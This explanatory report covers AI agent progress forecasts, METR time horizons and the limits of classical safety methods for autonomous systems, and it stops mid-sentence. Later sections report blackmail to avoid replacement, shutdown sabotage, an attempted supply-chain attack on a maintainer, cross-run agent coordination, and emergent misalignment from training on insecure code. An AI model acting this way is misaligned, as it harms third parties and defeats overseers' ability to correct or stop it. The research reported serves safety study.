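Brooks was right that the carmakers' dates were unrealistic, but his own date for an ordinary door-to-door driverless taxi now looks about a decade too late. His scorecards have stressed that people still help such cars remotely. This matters for how much labour the service saves, but it is weaker evidence that people do the driving, since Waymo's software keeps control while it requests guidance. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks predicted that humanoid robots' hands would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

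The carmakers promised too much and Brooks expected too little, which is a reason to be wary of confident predictions today that name a specific year.

### METR's time horizon

Most arguments about the pace of AI agents now refer to the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

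METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

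$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the fraction equals one half. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $(t/h)^b$ equals one quarter. If $b$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of under ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

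A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unsupervised. An agent that succeeds at such a task usually does so several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are more like new contractors than employees who know the project.

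METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

| Models released | Time for the 50% horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | About 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | About 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | About 89 days |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

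The estimates are also least reliable for long tasks, which readers care about most. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people completing only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. By May 2026 METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, the point where it would start to fail has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

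*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly this happened. In mid-January Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though the interval is too wide to show by how much.

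In a reanalysis from this autumn, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

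Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether difficulty for AI rises evenly with the time a task takes people. Across 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than extending it from half an hour to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth probably came from crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises. The later doublings were harder to achieve, which makes their speed more impressive.

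METR's newest analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, appeared on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months, in line with the 131 days above.

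Models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier were clearly below it. Yet METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so a design can apparently be competent without anyone wanting to use it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

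### The case for rapid spread

People who expect rapid spread usually begin with METR's trend and then argue that AI itself will speed up that trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which became known for a 2025 scenario called AI 2027. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

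As recently as August, the most bullish of these forecasters had put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Rundown AI reports, and guessed that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

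A surprise of that size is a good reason to change one's mind, but also to trust the model less about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why the model went wrong is highly preliminary. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the report that changed their minds most has a serious limitation. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

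The companies' own targets point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

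Anthropic concluded that people give Claude Code less freedom than it can handle. If that is true of models more generally, autonomy could keep spreading for some time even without better models. Users would only have to relax their settings and offices copy what programmers already do.

*METR Time Horizons* calculated at the start of 2026 that horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, but its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, further expansion has to wait for new chips.

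### The case for slow spread

The best-known statement of the slower view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, expecting its effects to be important but to unfold over decades. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any invention similarly becomes useful only after people build products around it and organisations change their habits, rules and staff. They expect the slowest uptake where mistakes are dangerous. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the move towards testing such tasks.

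This view is mostly about what happens after a model exists, so better models do not disprove it. For example, an organisation that buys an AI researcher still has to decide who signs off on the AI's work.

Until this autumn the slow side had little data on how agents did at real jobs. OpenAI has now published some. The Rundown AI gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks with no human stepping in:

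| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue against extrapolating from METR's plot. He estimates how recent models would do on METR's test from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizon is 33 times OpenAI's horizon on real work for the same models, and 41 times Google's. The gap is wider if the estimate uses the best models available on 1 September, which have an extrapolated METR horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

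A rough check with METR's formula supports part of this. Drawing the curve through the two October figures, using the midpoint of each range in the table (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of around 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. If these estimates are right, the length of task that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

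Two data points are weak evidence, especially since the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may just have learned what to delegate. Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This makes Naam's ratio of 33 a poor measure of how much METR exaggerates. But it doesn't justify the extrapolations, because employers have to deal with badly specified requests too.

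Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar at Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. Hong gave real tasks from Epoch's work to six models, two of which lead the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In June 2025 Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate control of risk. Sceptics often quote this prediction, but they less often mention that the same announcement predicted agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Both predictions could come true, since companies try out many uses of a new technology and keep a few. Gartner had earlier predicted that machines would take a third of all jobs by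 2025, which did not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys several hundred experts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In results from late 2025, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The general public expected 12%. If the market stays the same size, driverless trips would have to double roughly every year through 2030 to reach the experts' figure. Waymo's weekly rides most recently grew at about that rate. The panel also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, but that includes much assistance that isn't autonomous.

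Firms' forecasts about themselves have a better record than most. As TechInformed reports, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected use to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. Growth then exceeded expectations for a while. By the end of 2025 the two nearly matched, at just over 20% expected and just over 21% actual, although finance and professional services still underestimated their own growth. The record is short and the survey's wording changed partway through, but it suggests that firms can predict their own AI use about six months ahead. However, the change Lifland and colleagues describe would arrive faster than most firms plan.

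### A hundred steps in a row

Much of the disagreement comes down to reliability over long tasks, and the basic arithmetic is easy. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, each step succeeds 99% of the time, one failure ruins everything, and failures are independent of each other. The chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step task without an error. A small change in per-step reliability can make the difference between an agent that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

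An optimist can conclude from this that cutting the error rate tenfold makes the longest manageable job ten times longer, so steady improvement per step produces the exponential growth METR sees. A pessimist can reply that even the better agent's success rate falls back to 37% on a job of 1,000 steps.

But agents, like people, make mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes an error in a fraction $e$ of steps and then notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of its errors, its chance of finishing $n$ steps becomes

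$$\left(1-e(1-c)\right)^{n}$$

An agent that makes errors in 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of them finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, about as often as an agent that makes errors in 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Learning to notice mistakes can therefore help as much as learning to avoid them. Coding suits agents partly because a crash immediately reveals that something is wrong, and the agent can usually undo its last change.

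In other cases, repair may come too late. The hospital's delivery robot can turn round if it takes a wrong corridor, but if it gives a patient someone else's medicine, noticing a minute later may not help. For emailing a customer, transferring money or launching a missile, $c$ is close to zero unless something stops the action before it happens.

Starting again is another way to recover, if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not that independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was a little over two hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, where repetition does not help, and had mixed results on the rest.

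OpenAI's figures give a rough test of the simple arithmetic. If failures arrived at a constant rate, doubling the length of a job would square its chance of success, so October's 46% on the shorter tasks should have become about 21% on the longer ones. It was actually 35%. For March, the prediction would have been 5% and the actual figure was 13%. The same constant rate would put the 80% horizon at nearly 50 minutes in October, much longer than Naam's 12. The arithmetic seems to underestimate success on long jobs and overestimate it on short ones. Long jobs may have done better than predicted partly because agents recovered better from errors, and researchers may have delegated only the long tasks that looked promising. Short jobs would do worse than predicted if many failures come from an agent misunderstanding the request or lacking some knowledge, which can happen in a ten-minute task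 as easily as in a day-long one.

If so, agents will spread fastest where a person or a test can easily check the finished work, and horizons at 50% success may be a fair guide to the pace there. Where checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, or where errors are irreversible, the 80% and 99% horizons matter more, which are shorter and less certain.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

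The AI Futures Project's forecast is the first that can be checked. If the leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose research directions at the start of 2028, and no deliberate slowdown explains it, this fast forecast will have been too early. An error of a few months would mean little. OpenAI's target of March 2028 offers a similar test, as long as the company doesn't redefine "automated researcher" before then.

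Repeating OpenAI's table of real tasks with the same mix of work would be more informative than another headline horizon. An 80% horizon of several hours by late 2028 would be hard to reconcile with the slow view of what agents can do. If the 80% horizon stays below an hour while the 50% horizon reaches days, Naam's complaint was sound and agents will still need somebody to check their work.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that even restricted driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. If they reach that number in 2027, he will have been too cautious again. Gartner's figure for cancelled projects is a weaker sign of how fast agents are spreading, because a company that cancels one agent may well be replacing it with a better one.

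The surveys of American businesses could give the earliest warning of rapid spread through the wider economy. Firms now predict their own use of AI fairly well six months ahead, so a sudden jump in their expectations would probably appear before the jump in use. The surveys would be more useful still if the Census Bureau asked firms whether their AI can act without approval.

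## Why do established safety methods work less well on them?

Most of the tools safety engineers use are 50 to 70 years old, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of these tools. Engineers developed them for machines that cause harm when a part breaks, and the tools still work well for such machines. They work less well on a system that selects its own actions, because it can cause harm even when no part has broken.

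### Three standard methods and what they assume

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst lists every component and the ways it can fail, then traces what each failure would do to the whole machine. For the hospital's line-following robot, one entry might record that the distance sensor can go dead, that the robot would then not stop for a person, and that a second sensor would help.

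*Fault tree analysis* starts from the accident. The analyst writes "robot hits patient" at the top and works down through the possible causes, joining them with AND if all are needed and with OR if one is enough. Suppose the robot can hit someone only if the distance sensor and the bumper switch both fail, and each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of a collision is at most one in 100 million per trip. It would be much higher if a spilled drink could ruin both.

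In *requirements-based testing*, engineers write tests for each requirement in the specification. If the robot has to stop for anything within a metre, they put a trolley, a bed and a dummy in its way.

All of these methods require someone to list what to examine, whether failures, causes or required behaviours. This is realistic for the line-following robot, which has a modest number of parts, one route and two responses (follow the line or stop). The list may have gaps, but engineers can review it line by line and add to it after an incident.

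The planning robot's wheels, brakes and battery can go through the same FMEA. Its choice of route is harder to list. With four possible moves at each of 20 steps, the number of sequences is

$$4^{20}=1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

or about 1.1 trillion. Trying one sequence a second would take about 35,000 years. Engineers don't need to try them all, just as nobody tests a calculator on every pair of numbers. They can group similar situations and test a few from each group. But this works only if the robot behaves similarly in similar situations, which is mostly true of an ordinary path planner and much less certain for a neural network.

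Gianpiero Negri, who heads Amazon Robotics' safety centre, thinks the classical standards have the same problem. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), he writes that they assume designers fully specify the behaviour, analysts can enumerate the faults, and validation happens once. He argues that none of these assumptions holds for a million or more robots with learned components.

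*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* points out that requirements can themselves be unsafe or incomplete. Tests written from such requirements will not reveal these flaws.

Mobile robots also encounter people and objects that have nothing to do with their task. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier hazard analyses of service robots, including a robot that helps people stand up and can drive itself across a room to reach them. The published analysis of that robot listed no hazards from such encounters. Dogramadzi and colleagues propose prompts to make analysts consider them, but accept that nobody can guarantee a complete list, because a robot's working life and surroundings have no fixed limits.

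Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, adds that nobody can check before deployment whether a list is complete, and expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees of the same system. Language models can lengthen the list with little effort, but in one study that Siddique cites, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Even then, engineers who start from an AI's draft may spend their time checking it instead of looking for what it missed, which is Siddique's main worry.

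### Unforeseen conditions, incomplete goals and unreadable reasons

A system with no broken parts can still cause harm for at least three reasons: it meets conditions nobody foresaw, its goal leaves out something people care about, or it contains a learned component whose decisions nobody can explain by inspecting it.

Unforeseen conditions also cause problems for preprogrammed systems. The Airbus A320's software prevents the thrust reversers, which help the aircraft brake, from opening in the air. According to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), the software registered a landing when each main landing-gear strut carried at least 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. In one unusual landing, the aircraft did not meet these conditions at first, and the pilots could not override the software. The reversers opened nine seconds after touchdown, and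 the plane overran the runway and caught fire.

In the 2023 Cruise accident, the robotaxi selected the harmful action itself. It had already stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and chose to pull over while she was underneath the car. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, so a reviewer could easily have approved that behavior.

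An incomplete goal can cause harm even in familiar conditions. The planning robot has penalties for travel time and for passing close to people, but none for noise, so it may rattle past sleeping patients at three in the morning. A far more serious case involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. During cybersecurity testing, it pressured the maintainer of an open-source project in an attempt at a real supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people install. The UK AI Security Institute announced this in 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Most likely, the model's goal was to break in and gave too little weight to leaving outsiders alone. The model may also have misjudged where the test ended.

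When a learned component fails, engineers can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code, as they could with the Ariane software. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and small changes can have unexpected effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on security. Researchers have since found patterns inside such models that explain part of this, but only after the behaviour had been seen, and a hazard analysis has to identify dangerous behaviour before it occurs.

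These sources of failure need different remedies. More testing in varied conditions helps with unforeseen situations, but it does little to expose an incomplete goal if the testers judge the results by that same goal.

### Atkinson's distinction

David Atkinson, a robotics researcher who previously worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Muehlhauser in the interview *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems* that testing and formal methods (which use mathematical proof) have "little to do with ensuring desirable behavior". They help engineers avoid errors of design or implementation, so that the system behaves as designed, but people may still not want that behaviour.

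The noisy robot has no design error in this sense and would pass any test against its specification. INCOSE, the systems engineering council, has published slides that put such cases in a separate category, "unsafe but not unreliable".

Atkinson's distinction resembles the one between verification and validation, but he adds that validation is especially hard for autonomous systems because their full behaviour appears only in operation, when they respond to real and uncertain conditions. He therefore wanted to study how people come to trust such systems in use, and to turn the results into requirements. One of his draft requirements was that a system recognise when its behaviour could harm a person's interests. Atkinson acknowledged that this would pose several very hard problems for designers. A tester would need to know which interests count, and whether the system had recognised the harm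 or just happened to avoid it.

Testing helps to ensure desirable behaviour, such as slowing down near patients, once someone has written it into the specification, so "little to do with" is too strong. The distinction matters most for behaviour that people want but have not written down.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out in full. Analysts look for ways the system could lose control of a hazard, rather than for parts that may break.

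The basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or software) sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the current state of the process. If the model is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can give a disastrous command.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is the standard example of an accident that established safety methods can miss. The most probable explanation is that its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) attributes the unsafe command, disabling the thrusters in the air, to a process model that wrongly showed the lander on the ground. An FMEA of the legs, sensors and engines might not reveal this problem, since none of them failed.

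STPA has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, including the people and managers in it.
3. For each command, identify when it would be unsafe: when it is missing, when it is given at all, when it comes too early or too late, or when it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to issue each unsafe command, or to leave out a necessary one.

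This suits the planning robot, which has far fewer commands than routes. A single entry, "no stop command while a person is within braking distance", covers all 1.1 trillion sequences because it applies however the robot got there.

Negri's example is a warehouse robot that plans its own path, much like the one in the hospital. He identified nine unsafe control actions and selected nine scenarios that could lead to them. Most of the scenarios involve a wrong process model rather than broken hardware. In one, 15 people and eight robots crowd into the same area. Every component meets its specification, but their delays add up to 116 milliseconds, over the 100-millisecond limit for a stop command. In another, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At two metres a second, a robot would travel an extra 32 centimetres before reacting. The scenarios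 come from an analysis, not from accidents, and Amazon is still developing the resulting safety system.

Leveson gives the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, a chemical reacted with the catalyst, which everyone believed was impossible. The original catalyst did not react with the chemical, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. An automatic system closed a vent to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose until the reactor burst.

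The best evidence that STPA finds more than older methods comes from a fertiliser plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an expert team had analysed it using HAZOP, a method in which analysts consider deviations such as "no flow" at each point in the process. The team made 436 recommendations but overlooked the missing valve function that contributed to the fire. An STPA team less than half the size found it in less than half the time, without knowing about the incident. However, this evidence comes from one plant, and Leveson, who reports it, developed STPA.

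Analysts using STPA still have to imagine the circumstances in which a command becomes unsafe. In one of Negri's scenarios, staff wear yellow vests that don't match the robot's training data, a problem that is obvious only once somebody has suggested it.

Language-model agents are harder still, because an agent that can type any command into a computer has no short list of control actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI anyway, on the grounds that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The constraint is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what those capabilities are.

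### Teams of agents

Interactions are a particular problem when several AI agents share a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. In the basic version, the coders could not message each other.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget was enough to treat only 14 patients, half of the 28 who had sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which one to give up.

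Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for the two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Someone who had tested it only on the news task would have greatly underestimated its gap on sepsis.

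Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume somebody else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it was missing patients, and fix the problem once they noticed it. The table shows how much various changes to the basic team improved its results, averaged over the models, and how much of the improvement those three behaviours statistically explain.

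| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The gain from group chat was small enough to be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best when one agent had the authority to change any module and everyone had a written statement of what safety required. On the news task, even this arrangement closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

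The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether agents had tested for, noticed and fixed problems, but it already knew how each run had turned out. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models. The study also covers only Anthropic's models, on tasks chosen because earlier work had found a gap.

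The earlier *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was broader, using 12 tasks and including two OpenAI models. On average, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In simulated consultancies, when some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. But refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap for the main model. When single agents did take part, they also wrote proposals that were less harmful.

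An FMEA with one entry per agent would find little wrong with any of these teams. Each coder did its assigned module, and people usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. Leveson's framework fits better because it includes responsibility and authority in the control structure. She also lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion, which involved only human staff.

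### Do goal-seeking systems tend to protect themselves?

Omohundro argues that a system can develop harmful aims that nobody gave it. One example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so if it can foresee being unplugged, plans that prevent this will score higher than plans that allow it. Nothing in its goal counts against hurting the person who reaches for the plug. More money and computing power would also help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, by theft if necessary. It likewise has a reason to copy itself and to resist any change to its goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly counters them.

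Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part about resources into mathematics. They divide the world into regions and add up the agent's utility over them. Pick one region, and let $u$ be the best the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from it. Let $u^{*}$ be what it can achieve elsewhere with resources from that region, provided that taking them pays for itself. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the state of that region can matter to the agent. If

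$$u^{*}>u+\Delta$$

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that doesn't care about the region at all has $\Delta=0$, so any useful gain is enough.

Suppose the hospital robot has an arm and scores a point per delivery. It can make 40 deliveries a shift on its own battery, or 50 if it unplugs a patient's monitor to recharge. If the designer set no penalty for unplugging equipment, or a penalty of less than ten points, the best plan includes unplugging the monitor, even without any malice. The proof is short, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, but it is useful because it shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs.

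Agents in the model trade only while trading gets them more than taking would, which weakens some critics' objection that intelligent systems would cooperate because trade is useful too. A better objection is that real systems are bounded and often narrow, while the theorem is about an agent that finds the best possible plan, which no real system does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave like the agents in it, but they answer that a sufficiently powerful approximation probably would if it could work out how. Omohundro goes further and argues that weaker systems will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motives.

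Omohundro's reply assumes much of what is in dispute, because a system can pursue self-improvement only if it can consider it. The hospital's actual planning robot searches over routes on a map. Its possible actions don't include unplugging a monitor, and a faster processor would only make it better at finding routes. The argument applies much more naturally to language-model agents, which can run commands, open accounts and write programs.

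Experiments with such agents have found behaviour that resembles the drives, at least in artificial settings. In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment. The same year, the research group Palisade gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions not to interfere, in up to 97% of runs.

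But the shutdown results depended heavily on how clear the instructions were and where they appeared. When researchers at Google DeepMind reran an early version and stated explicitly that shutdown took priority over the task, the models complied. This suggests the models were trying to finish a job under conflicting instructions more than trying to survive. That interpretation also fits Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either.

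The 2026 incidents were less contrived because they involved real systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that in the UK tests, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across separate runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. In a case described in an OpenAI talk, an agent justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing. These agents gathered resources that helped with their tasks, as Omohundro predicted. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting drive to do so, or that the behaviour would appear in narrow systems.

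### Is this ordinary engineering?

Many safety engineers think critics exaggerate how much autonomy changes safety engineering. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers have to supplement them. They point out that London's Docklands Light Railway has run driverless trains for decades with a good safety record. Its designers kept people off the tracks and controlled traffic with signals, so little unexpected happens on the line. On this view, making an autonomous system safe on a road or in a hospital ward is the same problem with more uncertainty.

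Many of the established methods still apply unchanged. The planning robot's brakes, motors, wiring and battery need the same FMEA as the line-following robot's. Fault trees still work for combinations of hardware failures, and engineers should still look for single points of failure, where one fault is enough to cause an accident. Requirements-based tests still suit functions with a fixed response, such as the emergency stop button.

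McDermid and colleagues add steps to cover what the established methods leave out. Engineers define the operating conditions, look for hazards scenario by scenario, and plan what the system should do if it leaves those conditions and nobody can take over. They analyse errors in the system's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. For learned components, they also examine the training data and test on data the developers did not use.

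This account is convincing for a robot with one job, but less so for general-purpose agents. McDermid and colleagues' examples of the machine-learning part in use are a wildfire-detecting satellite, an emergency braking system and medical decision support. People know in advance roughly what each of these systems is for and what it can do, but hardly anyone could describe an agent with a command line and an internet connection in the same way. McDermid and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs, even for the simpler systems.

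## How much operating experience would show that such a system is safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a system is safe is to run it for a long time and count what goes wrong. This works on a neural network as well as on a lift, and nobody has to list the system's routes or failures beforehand. But the rarer the failures have to be, the longer the system has to run. A few thousand trips can show whether a delivery robot often bumps into people, while no practical amount of flying could show that an airliner's control software meets its safety target.

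### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital's planning robot makes 20 trips a day for a year, 7,300 in all, and injures nobody. It may still be dangerous. A robot that injures someone on average once in 10,000 trips would have about an even chance of getting through the year without injuring anyone.

To see what the clean year does prove, let $p$ be the chance of an injury on any one trip. Assume that $p$ stays the same and that trips don't affect one another. The chance of $n$ trips in a row without an injury is

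$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of $p$ that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies $e^{-pn}=0.05$, which gives

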